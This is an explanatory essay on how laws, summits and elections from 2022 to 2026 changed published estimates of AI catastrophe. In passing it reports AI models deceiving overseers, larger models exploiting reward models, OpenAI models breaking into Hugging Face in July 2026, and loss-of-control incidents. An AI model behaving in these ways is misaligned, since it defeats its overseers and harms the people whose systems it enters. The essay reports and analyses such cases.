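# How Political Events Have Changed Estimates of the Probability of AI Catastrophe

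## What a stated probability of AI catastrophe is, and which political events are cited

A p(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. Some AI researchers, forecasters and company heads publish such a figure and occasionally revise it. They have no formula and no past AI catastrophes to count, so they rely on their judgement of how capable AI systems will become, whether engineers can keep them under control, and what companies and governments will do in the meantime. A law, a summit or an election can therefore change the estimate. Some people became more hopeful after governments took a sudden interest in AI in 2023, and others became more pessimistic after US policy turned toward faster development in 2025.

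### The September 2026 debate

Most of the public first encountered these figures in one week. On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and wrote on X that it and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade" and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes both posts.

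Coxon's complaint was mostly about incentives. According to Stanciuc, he called the safety work at both companies inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not be making that decision alone. This is close to a political argument, but a technical incident also played a part. Coxon told *Wired* that a July break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face had helped spur him to speak, according to Hall in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*.

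Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, and Senator Bernie Sanders called senators to a briefing. People had given similar warnings before, and researchers had already resigned over safety. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks that fear spreads easily and that the public had changed more than the message had, because a year of striking AI results and the Hugging Face incident had left people ready to listen.

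Critics also attacked the figures themselves. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed the extinction predictions as irresponsible and unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*. He then singled out Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a founder of modern AI, who has long given a figure of 10% to 20%. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk rather than predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that a percentage gives scientific authority to a claim with no data behind it.

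Hinton partly agrees with that. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) quotes him telling CNN in August that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". A guess can still reveal what someone believes, and a change in it can reveal what changed their mind. But if a figure of 10% could as easily have been 15%, a change as small as two points after a summit is noise.

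### What the figures measure

Hubinger's statement is unusually complete because it gives both an outcome (everyone dies) and a time span (ten years, so until about September 2036). Others changed it almost immediately when they repeated it. Shendruk restated the deadline as 2030, which makes the claim much stronger. That date matches a separate remark, by Coxon, that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces Coxon's post, which gives no percentage for that date. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, presented the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition that is not in Hubinger's sentence.

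Hinton's range of 10% to 20% has been reported as the probability of two different outcomes. In 2025 TechSpot reported it as the chance of AI eventually taking control away from humans. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. By October 2026 Constantin was reporting it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades. People could lose control and survive, so extinction by that route should be less likely, and the same range may therefore be a more pessimistic claim when applied to extinction. Or Hinton may use the two descriptions loosely, which seems at least as plausible for a number he calls a gut feeling.

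His time span has changed more clearly. On the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026, he called 10% a not unreasonable estimate and said that the window for such a disaster had shrunk. He once put it at 30 to 50 years, then at 10 to 20, and now at perhaps ten or less, according to the Chinese technology news service 凤凰网科技 (2026), in *“AI教父”辛顿*. Spread evenly over ten years, the same 10% risk is about 1.05% a year, four times the roughly 0.26% a year it would be over forty years.

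Other speakers count milder outcomes as well. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios there is a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which need not mean extinction. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, the philosopher Toby Ord recalls that his figure of 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human aims covers a century and includes any permanent loss of humanity's potential. The mathematician Timothy Gowers counts only extinction, and writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that a 30% chance of it within five years is not an extreme position in some circles.

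The differences between Hubinger's, Amodei's and Ord's numbers are therefore not simply disagreements. For political news, the relevant comparison is between one person's earlier and later answers to the same question. A revision is a dated change between those answers, whether the person gives a new number or only says that it rose or fell.

### Overall and conditional estimates

Maxwell's added phrase, "without proper safeguards", turns an overall estimate into a conditional one. An overall estimate is the probability of catastrophe averaged over everything that might happen, including in politics. A conditional estimate is the probability if some stated thing happens, such as a treaty or an unchecked race.

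Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster sees two possible futures. In one, governments impose an effective brake on dangerous AI development, and she puts the chance of catastrophe there at 5%. In the other, companies and countries race, and she puts it at 25%. She thinks the brake has a 40% chance of happening. Her overall estimate weights each conditional estimate by the chance of its future:

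0.40 × 5% + 0.60 × 25% = 17%

Then an election goes badly for regulation, and she cuts the chance of a brake to 10%:

0.10 × 5% + 0.90 × 25% = 23%

Her overall estimate has risen by six points because she has learned that a race is more likely. Her two conditional estimates have not changed, since she has learned nothing new about how dangerous a race would be. If she accepted the other numbers but kept her overall estimate at 17%, she would be contradicting herself.

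The size of the revision is the change in the chance of a brake (30 points) multiplied by the gap between the two conditional estimates (20 points). If the gap were 2 points, the same election would move her estimate by only 0.6 of a point. Two people who interpret the political news identically can therefore revise by very different amounts if they disagree about how much a brake would help. Someone who already expected the result also revises less, because a rational estimate today equals the average of the estimates one expects to hold later (conservation of expected evidence).

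Statements about AI catastrophe are often conditional even when they don't appear to be. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board in the week of the September debate. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and most people could then die. Axios printed the statement among the p(doom) figures. It assumes that someone builds superintelligence and that alignment has not improved by then. A treaty that stopped its development would lower Christiano's overall estimate, which he does not give there, but would make his statement no less true. Similarly, in a survey by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland that Scribner charts, experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5% on the current path. New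 regulation would change that path without showing the estimate to be wrong.

The separation is less clean in practice than in the arithmetic. "A treaty" is a vague condition, and news about which treaties governments are willing to sign can change what a forecaster takes it to mean. If those treaties turn out to be weak, her estimate of the probability of catastrophe given a treaty should rise too.

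### Causal and evidential changes

When a stated probability changes, it may be unclear whether the world became more dangerous or the forecaster became better informed. Ord illustrates this distinction with climate change, where there were two pieces of good news within a few years.

The first concerned emissions. Climate scientists had used four standard pathways for the century's greenhouse gas emissions, and many of the direst forecasts assumed the worst of them. The world is now clearly heading somewhere between the lower two, partly because people cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been. Human action reduced the risk, which Ord calls a causal change.

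The other piece of news was about climate sensitivity, roughly the warming that would follow if carbon dioxide in the atmosphere doubled from its pre-industrial level. For forty years the likely range had been 1.5°C to 4.5°C. "Likely" meant a two-thirds chance, which left about a 1 in 6 chance of a higher value, and much of the existential risk came from those higher values. The UN's climate panel has since narrowed the range to between 2.5°C and 4°C, with a 95% chance that the true value is below 5°C. This was an evidential change, because scientists had learned that the worst cases were less likely than they had feared, while the atmosphere's response to carbon had stayed the same.

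The American chip export controls of October 2022 have both a causal and an evidential effect. The causal effect is on the supply of computing power, because the controls keep the most advanced AI chips out of China and delay a Chinese industry that could make them. Slowing one competitor might lower the probability of catastrophe by giving the other time for safety work, or might raise it by sharpening the rivalry. The controls are also evidence of political will, meaning how much cost and delay governments and companies will accept to make AI safer. Ord calls them "a major sign of serious intent" to control access to the computing power that advanced AI needs. An observer who had assumed that the American government would never interfere with the chip trade learned that this assumption had been wrong even before October 2022.

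If a later government lifts the controls, their causal effect fades. They remain evidence that a government was once willing to impose them, though the repeal is also evidence.

### The events of 2022 to 2024

People who revised their estimates for political reasons mostly cite the same few governance events. A governance event is a law, order, summit, election, new institution or company commitment that is relevant to how AI is overseen.

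- 7 October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy and manufacture certain high-end chips, as the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022).
- 22 March 2023: the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory announced such a pause.
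- 30 May 2023: the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hinton signed it, as did his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
- 30 October 2023: President Joe Biden signed the order that stands in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Developers of the largest models had to report their safety tests to the government. The order also dealt with privacy, algorithmic discrimination and disruption to jobs, according to the AI-law database AGORA, in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.
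- 1–2 November 2023: Britain held the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, China among them, and the European Union signed a declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI.
- November 2023: Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks.
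- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Newsom objected that it singled out models by size and cost, and could give the public a false sense of security.

The veto is the exception among these events, and it came after the political mood had begun to turn. Ord describes "an amazing shift in the Overton window", the range of policies that politicians can support without being dismissed as extreme, over the sixteen months up to his talk. His claim is about what politicians could say, and far fewer of the listed events were binding. The export controls and parts of the Biden order had legal force, but the letters and the Bletchley declaration did not oblige any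 company to do anything. Anyone who lowered their p(doom) because of the events of 2023 was mainly treating them as evidence of later action.

### The events of 2025 and 2026

Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and the later action in Washington went the other way for a time.

- 20 January 2025: Trump revoked the Biden order on his first day in office, a revocation that the legal database Counsel Stack records in *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Three days later he signed a replacement, in the Federal Register (2025), under which officials had to review everything agencies had done under the old order and write an action plan for AI.
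- 10–11 February 2025: France hosted the Paris summit, a successor to Bletchley, under the name AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration.
- 3 June 2025: the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test models, with more stress on national security and American competitiveness.
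- 1 July 2025: the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from a budget bill a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for years. The House had passed a ten-year version in May.
- 23 July 2025: the White House published its AI Action Plan, built around lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and exports of American AI. The plan also included government evaluation of leading models for security risks and research into how AI systems work internally.
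- 29 September 2025: Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter successor to the bill he had vetoed. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and their employees gain protection when they raise concerns.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signed an order setting up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Later that month Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the RAISE Act, with duties similar to California's.

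The Senate vote and the two state laws count against reading 2025 as a plain retreat. The laws are narrower than the rules supporters of SB 1047 wanted, but they bind the largest developers, which the Bletchley declaration did not.

The events of 2026 are even harder to sort into one direction. *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (Scribner, 2026) describes a voluntary White House review scheme that can give the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. It also reports that in June the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and later let Mythos return in a limited form with added safeguards. An administration committed to acceleration had thus used a stronger power against a specific model than anything in the Biden order. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a call for governments to create a coordinated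 way of slowing risky jumps in capability. Constantin reports that on 13 October Hinton, Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for a global organisation that would write rules for confining AI models with hacking abilities and record any failures.

Congress had passed no mandatory national framework for AI companies when the September debate began. Scribner's list of the proposals before Congress included the AI Guardrails Act, the Secure AI Development Act, the Stop Rogue AI Act and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which Sanders has championed. The main objection to such measures was that slowing American companies could give China the lead.

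## The view that government attention lowered the risk

Before 2023, many people who argued for a high p(doom) assumed that governments would not act, either because politicians would notice the danger too late or because companies would persuade them that there wasn't one. The executive order, the Bletchley summit and the new safety institutes suggested that this assumption was too pessimistic, and some people lowered their estimates.

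Every overall estimate includes a guess about how governments will behave. If they behave better than guessed, and nothing else has changed for the worse, the estimate should fall. On 3 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley summit ended, a commenter called JWS made a version of this point under Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), which argues that a social response was foreseeable. JWS wrote that many projections of AI doom have no way to account for society reacting by slowing or pausing AI progress. These projections would overstate the risk if societies do react.

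Officials could also now discuss ideas they had once dismissed. According to *What is the White House executive order on AI*, the order was notable for mentioning existential risks, which would have been outside the Overton window a year earlier. In January 2024, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit long known for its pessimism about AI, called the change "a glimmer of hope". MIRI now thought it more likely that governments could enact "meaningful regulations" to forestall smarter-than-human AI with the wrong aims. Lizka (2024) wrote in *2023*, a round-up of that year's news, that AI safety had gone mainstream and that states had developed safety-oriented regulation.

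### The 2023 forum thread

Jay Bailey, a software engineer from Brisbane who had moved into AI safety, wrote in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *How did you update on AI Safety in 2023* that he had lowered his p(doom) from about 30% to about 25%. He attributed the fall "mainly" to governments starting to take AI seriously after GPT-4 came out, which he had not predicted.

Bailey said that his timelines, meaning the dates by which he expected AI to reach given abilities, had not changed. The only ability of GPT-4 that really surprised him was that it could handle more than text. He called the governments' reaction a double surprise, because a model that had hardly surprised him had alarmed them. He had apparently assumed that governments would need a bigger shock before they acted, so he learned much more about political will than about AI.

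A five-point drop in his estimate is modest only if he thought governments could reduce the risk a great deal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he put the chance of catastrophe at 35% if governments failed to act effectively and at 15% if they succeeded. Lowering his overall estimate from 30% to 25% would then mean raising the chance of effective action from 25% to 50%. That is a large change of mind about governments, but 2023 was a surprising year. If he thought effective action would reduce the risk by only ten points, the same revision would mean raising the chance of action by 50 points, which is much harder to justify from a summit and an executive order.

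The word "mainly" leaves room for other causes. Bailey had become less worried about misalignment in the next five years and more worried about misuse, because language models did not seem to pursue goals of their own by default. He found this only somewhat reassuring, since people could already get the models to act like agents, and he expected the models to get better at it within a generation or two. He also disclosed that he was about to join Britain's AI Safety Institute. That gave him a reason to think well of the institute, although he may have taken the job because he already did.

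Bailey wrote that much of the institute's benefit came from "building a mature field around AI policy and evaluations before we need it". Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how it behaves. If governments waited until he thought the threat from misaligned AI was imminent, they might be too late. He was less sure about an immediate pause in development and would have preferred one after another year or two, though he knew that might not be possible.

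In another discussion on the forum, Bailey had questioned a plan for the leading laboratories to slow down only at "crunch time", the last stretch before dangerous systems, and asked whether anyone had criteria for recognising when it had begun. A government body with years of practice in testing models could help write such criteria, but it could not make anyone stop when a model met them, at least not with the powers Britain gave its institute.

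Another commenter in the thread had also lowered their p(doom), crediting a "dramatic shift in the Overton window". They gave no figure but called the reduction moderate, because their timelines had also shortened. The commenter no longer worried that people in AI safety were "cranks", because Hinton and Bengio had lent their support. They were also more hopeful that evaluations would be useful, because governments and companies were open to them.

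This second commenter was also more optimistic about using human feedback to train AI to behave reasonably in normal situations. A follow-up in the thread withdrew some of that optimism, quoting Sherjil Ozair, a former DeepMind employee who had found that larger models were better at exploiting the reward model, the program that stands in for human judgement during training. So even within this thread, the condition that nothing else had changed for the worse did not hold.

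The same commenter had become more hopeful about politics in general but less sure about a pause, the most prominent political demand of the year. They had once been about 90% in favour of a six-month pause, mostly as a way to wake people up, but had come to doubt that anyone could time it well, because campaigners would have to start a couple of years early and could not choose when they succeeded. They also thought a pause might let the rest of the field catch up with the leaders, leaving less time for careful work at the end. They still thought it a good bet to make a pause part of the public conversation.

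In a separate forum post from 2023, a writer described moving from deep uncertainty to thinking that the risk was low in absolute terms, though still unjustifiably high. The writer thought that politicians and the public had turned out to understand the problem, so anyone's estimate should drop unless they believed that alignment had fallen further behind. But the writer also gave technical reasons, such as doubts that early advanced systems would be reliable enough to take over the world, and did not give a probability for either the earlier or the later view.

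### Better-known researchers

Few prominent researchers have lowered a published estimate and named government attention as the reason. Daniel Kokotajlo comes closest. In an online discussion in spring 2023, when he worked at OpenAI, he put the probability of AI doom at 70%. Another participant remembered his estimate being 85% shortly before and asked why it had dropped. Kokotajlo did not dispute the earlier estimate and explained the change.

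Hinton and Bengio had publicly said they were worried. The public and elites had responded better than Kokotajlo expected to the pause letter and to a series of podcast interviews with MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. The large AI companies, especially OpenAI, had repeatedly said that superintelligence might come soon, might kill everyone and needed regulation. Kokotajlo also mentioned some encouraging results in alignment and in interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, but thought they did not come close to solving the problem.

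Governments had done very little by then, and the Bletchley summit and the Biden order were still months away, so Kokotajlo was revising his expectations of what governments would do. He had feared that the companies would insist AI was safe, dismiss those who disagreed as fanatics, and convince the government for long enough that it acted too late. He now thought this less likely, and thought it somewhat more likely that good regulation would hold off dangerous AI for years. He still expected the government to regulate and fail, because companies would water down the rules or because competition with China would make everyone reconsider when the time came to slow down.

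Kokotajlo's revision was much larger than Bailey's, both in percentage points (fifteen against five) and in odds. Bailey's odds of catastrophe fell by about 22%, from 3:7 to 1:3. Kokotajlo's fell by about 59%, from 17:3 to 7:3, and his chance of a good outcome doubled from 15% to 30%. But he also said that he felt much more uncertain and unstable about his p(doom) than about his timelines, so the exact size of the drop deserves little weight.

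Another participant replied that events had also gone better than they expected, but that their p(doom) had gone up. They thought some especially bad futures had become less likely, but so had some especially good ones, which had given them most of their hope. In one, AI progress stalled before it reached human level. In another, humanity handled the risk with unusual competence, and by this stage the leading companies would already be making serious efforts to avoid a race and governments would have fully worked-out proposals for regulation. Kokotajlo answered that he had considered both futures very unlikely since about 2021. The two largely agreed about what had happened, but their estimates moved in opposite directions because they had started with different expectations.

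MIRI changed its view without giving a numerical probability. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI reported that it had become increasingly pessimistic about solving alignment in time and, "relatively speaking", more hopeful about agreements between governments to stop frontier AI development for a very long time. It made public communication and policy its top priority. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments worked together internationally to suspend frontier research.

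The greater hope and the bleak forecast are compatible, because the forecast is conditional on there being no international halt. Suppose, for illustration, that "extremely likely" means 95% and that a halt would reduce the risk to 20%. If the chance of a halt rises from 2% to 7%, the overall estimate falls from 93.5% to about 89.8%. Someone who makes that revision has good reason to move their career into policy, even though they still think disaster is very likely. It is doubtful that MIRI's estimate fell even this much, since its growing pessimism about alignment would have raised it.

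Other well-known people support this view less clearly. Ord called the shift in the Overton window amazing, but his verdict on the risk itself was more mixed. In 2024 a reader guessed that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate had fallen, because Bostrom had welcomed the greater attention to AI's dangers and had begun to worry that humanity might never build advanced AI. Someone who had listened to a later interview with Bostrom thought his estimate had risen, at least when it included dangers other than AI.

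### How attention could reduce the risk

Government attention makes AI systems safer only if it leads someone to act differently. People who lowered their estimates of the risk thought attention could do this in several ways, and by the end of 2024 some of these had progressed further than others.

Testing models before release is the most direct way government attention could lower the risk. If testers find that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, or that it tries to deceive its overseers, the developer can fix the problem or hold the model back. Leaders from many of the countries at Bletchley agreed to collaborate on such tests, according to Linklaters' *Global AI summit prompts flurry of activity on AI safety* (2023). In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American AI Safety Institute access to major new models before release. The American and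 British institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. Governments therefore gained access to models while most forecasters still thought the worst dangers were some way off, though only with the companies' consent, and neither institute could block a release.

The Biden order's reporting requirements had more legal force and could give officials information that a company might prefer to keep to itself. They applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, several times what outside researchers think GPT-4 needed. The Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for regular reports in September 2024 but had not finalized it by the end of the year.

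Early attention can also make stricter law easier to pass later, because legislators have gained some expertise and already recognise the problem. The European Union had got furthest. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, with duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models due to start a year later. The attention of 2023 was only partly responsible. The European Commission had proposed the act in 2021, but negotiators settled the rules for those models in 2023. Stricter law was still mostly a hope in the United States, where Congress had passed no comparable act and Newsom had vetoed SB 1047.

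Talks between countries continued in Seoul in May 2024, and in November ten members, including the United States, Britain and the European Union, held the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, was not a member. How much its absence matters depends on the purpose of the talks. *On the UK Summit*, a collection of reactions to Bletchley, includes an argument that a full international framework would eventually have to include Russia and even North Korea, but that China's full participation would make that far easier. Another commentator in the collection was confident that the United States and China together could bring the others into line. A critic called the effort regressive because it worked outside the United Nations. By the end of 2024 the talks had produced shared language and research, but no limit on what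 any country could build.

### The objection that attention is not constraint

A government can hold summits and found institutes without changing what any AI company plans to build. Most of the 2023 measures were voluntary, and a later government could reverse nearly all of them, so Lizka's description of them as "safety-oriented regulation" is generous.

People made this objection at the time. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, told GZERO Media (2023) that the Biden order was an "important first step" but regretted that it only set minimum safety standards and did not prohibit some really harmful uses. Brent Skorup of the libertarian Mercatus Center complained to the same outlet that the order went too far. Even these modest measures therefore had opponents who might one day be in a position to repeal them. Forrester's *UK AI Safety Summit Was Both A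 Success And A Missed Opportunity* (2023) accurately listed the declaration and the institutes under "Signaling Successes".

Supporters did not necessarily dispute the facts. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, acknowledged in *AI Safety Newsletter #25* that the White House was still gathering information and developing best practices. It valued the order partly as a signal of "a clear commitment to address growing AI risks". MIRI, too, had said that public opinion would need to shift further before the world changed course. In reply to the objection, supporters say they saw the 2023 measures as a start rather than the solution, and that a government with testers, reports and foreign counterparts can legislate faster than one without them.

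That reply explains a small revision well, but not a large one. Trump revoked Biden's order, the firmest American measure, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it, which shows how fragile the commitment was. The American institute was harder to reverse and kept testing models under its new name.

Someone revising sensibly in late 2023 would also have allowed for a reversal, because the United States was due to hold a presidential election within a year. If Bailey's 25% was a proper overall estimate, it already included some chance that a new president would revoke the order. The revocation should then raise his estimate only to the extent that he had thought revocation unlikely, and it would not show that he had been wrong to lower his estimate earlier.

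A harder problem for this view is that attention might increase the danger. In an older comment about activism, Bailey himself mentioned the argument that raising awareness of AI risk tends to make people more likely to race to build advanced AI, with OpenAI as the example. Governments could respond in the same way. Officials who come to believe that AI will be immensely powerful may want their country to have it first, and Kokotajlo had already named competition with China as a reason why regulation might fail. When someone complained that pessimists had underrated governments before ChatGPT, another forum writer replied that the right level of pessimism remained to be seen, and that governments would likely intervene within a few years in catastrophically counterproductive ways. Bailey's judgement that the British institute is a net benefit is reasonable, but it doesn't show how attention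 affects governments in general.

### What they have said since 2025

Neither Bailey nor the second commenter in the thread appears to have published a new figure. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and became better known for forecasting when powerful AI will arrive. According to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, he has since moved those dates back and sees the delay as a narrow window for action. He still thinks no one has solved the problem of making advanced AI act reliably in humanity's interests. A later arrival would give governments more time, but his new dates do not show whether he still believes they will use it well.

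MIRI has kept to its new strategy. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for an international halt. Its title is a conditional forecast, similar to the one from December 2024, and doesn't indicate how likely they think a halt has become.

Reactions to the Paris summit of February 2025 show how hard it had become to tell which events were good news. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* includes the verdict that the meeting was "a betrayal of the previous two summits". But Daniel Eth, an AI policy researcher quoted there, was proud of the United States and Britain for refusing to sign the declaration, because the text had sidelined loss of control and the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A forecaster who treated the American refusal as a retreat from safety could be misreading it, even if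 Vance's speech left little doubt about his own priorities.

Some people outside the original group still count governance as a reason for hope. *My AI Vibes are Shifting*, a later forum post, lists the growing number of credible AI companies under "less risk", because governance between them could stop any single company from deploying a catastrophic system. That hope depends more on the structure of the market than on anything governments have done. Government attention plays a more direct part in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a forum post from 2026. Recent loss-of-control incidents and the "flurry of interest" they provoked among companies and officials made the writer more optimistic about stopping a rogue superintelligence in time, though only to 30%. The writer's overall p(doom) still rose, to a modest extent because of new evidence but mostly because they decided that their earlier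 method of calculating it had been completely wrong.

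## The view that the 2025 change in US policy raised the risk

Much of the optimism in 2023 depended on what governments would do next. In 2025 the US government revoked or opposed many of the measures that had encouraged people, and some observers concluded that the risk had grown again. They reverse the earlier argument, reasoning that a forecaster should raise her estimate if governments do worse than she expected.

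The reversal went beyond Biden's order, whose reporting duties Congress did not replace. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #46* reports that the Biden administration also issued a framework for worldwide AI chip sales in its final weeks. Trump rescinded that framework in May 2025. At the Paris summit three months earlier, Vance had promised to encourage "pro-growth AI policies" and welcomed the deregulatory mood among the other delegations, so he hoped to loosen rules abroad too.

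This happened while many people were coming to expect very capable AI sooner than they had before. By early 2025 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both expected it within about three years. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra thought AI could probably do nearly all fully remote jobs in six to eight years, at least five years sooner than she had predicted in 2023.

Shorter timelines make it matter more who is in office now. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if dangerous AI arrives under a president who refuses to restrain it, and at 15% if it arrives after he has left. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that it arrives before January 2029, her overall estimate is 18%. If new models persuade her to raise that chance to 50%, her estimate becomes 22.5%, although she thinks no worse of the president than before. Under a more cautious president, the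 same technical news would have left her at 15%. (The example ignores the danger of having less time for safety research, which would raise the estimate under any president.)

### The first reactions

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written soon after Trump's inauguration in early 2025, argued that recent events had made many plans for governing AI obsolete. It listed seven developments, and the new presidency was only one of them. Others were technical or commercial, such as OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek's success in copying that approach cheaply.

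The author thought that many people in AI governance had planned for another Democratic administration, sometimes without noticing. A national version of SB 1047 now looked less likely to work, as did any international agreement not designed with Trump in mind. Working through Britain and the European Union also looked like a weaker strategy, because Trump was unlikely to copy European rules and the author believed that the Europeans were already softening them for fear of retaliation. The author also lost a little confidence in controls on computing power, though for a technical reason, because DeepSeek had done so much with so little of it.

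The post was less pessimistic about the administration itself. It said that it was too early to know whether Trump would take the risk seriously, and that preventing extinction was not a partisan issue. It described an international agreement as far more important than before, but expressed uncertainty about whether one had become more or less likely. It gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning back the House in 2026 and a 50% chance of winning the presidency in 2028, but gave no probability of catastrophe.

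The Paris summit in February removed some of that uncertainty. *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* describes the earlier summits as perhaps the most promising route to international coordination on safety. Its author tried to write that one bad declaration need not end the series, but no longer believed it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI governance researcher quoted there, had argued after Bletchley that later summits should move toward binding commitments, and now thought governments had "slammed the brakes". Meanwhile, the European Union was withdrawing a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI.

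These are strong claims that the risk rose, but none gives a probability. The closest is the author's remark that Vance meant to take "the path that gets us all killed", which is a forecast of what would happen if the policy continued and leaves open whether it would.

### "Have we already lost?"

The fullest account of this pessimism came a year later in *Have we already lost?* (2026), a series posted in April on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk. Its author was judging a strategy they had helped design, since they had helped write the blog post that proposed responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and to hold back if the tests go badly.

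In the title, the author asks whether the AI safety community has passed a point after which doom is both likely and effectively outside its control. The author answers no, but finds it telling that the question had come to seem unavoidable.

The first part describes the plan as the author understood it in mid-2024. Companies would promise in advance to pause if their models became truly dangerous. Nobody expected to halt AI development in the near future, but the political will for such promises seemed achievable. Safety researchers would use the extra time to get useful work out of AI systems that were strong but not too strong. Their methods for controlling these systems could be improvised, as long as they worked on models able to double or triple the speed of research. Finally, people would use this AI labour to develop technical and political solutions. The author admits that this last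 step got the least thought, and that many hoped to "wing it".

The plan led people to invest heavily in Anthropic, tests of dangerous abilities, and practical methods for aligning current models. The author thinks the community largely carried it out. A commenter replied that the plan belonged only to the people around the Constellation research centre, and that others in the field had worked to keep different plans viable. The plan's failure is therefore weaker evidence about the whole field than the title suggests.

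In the second part, *Have we already lost?* gives five reasons for more pessimism.

1. Voluntary company commitments seemed unlikely to hold.
2. AI was progressing fast enough that nobody could rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. The author cites measurements by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which showed steady exponential growth in the length of tasks that AI could complete.
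3. The most ambitious safety research had largely not paid off. This included attempts to reverse-engineer the internal workings of models and to build AI scientists that do not pursue goals.
4. Anthropic had come to employ most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, where in 2024 it had employed only the largest share. If the company was wrong about an important question, or let profit bend its judgement, most of the field could go wrong with it.
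5. The US administration explicitly opposed "AI safety". It had revoked or resisted many of the developments that the author had counted as good signs, and had antagonised allies whose help any international agreement would need.

Only the fifth reason is about the government. The first is about governance inside companies, the second and third are technical, and the fourth is about how a small professional community is organised. The author thought on election night in November 2024 that AI governance was on "hard mode", and believed that later events had confirmed it. But the other four reasons would mostly still apply if the election had gone differently.

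Readers disputed several of these claims. One called the claim about Anthropic an exaggeration, and another thought it plausible for technical work but false for policy and public opinion. One commenter objected to the author's description of the administration as "exceedingly stupid, corrupt, and chaotic", arguing that a national problem cannot be solved if half the voters think they are hated. The same commenter thought Anthropic could have won credibility on the right by speaking out about racial bias in AI models. If that is correct, some of the administration's hostility was avoidable and might still be reversible, which is a reason to raise the risk estimate by less.

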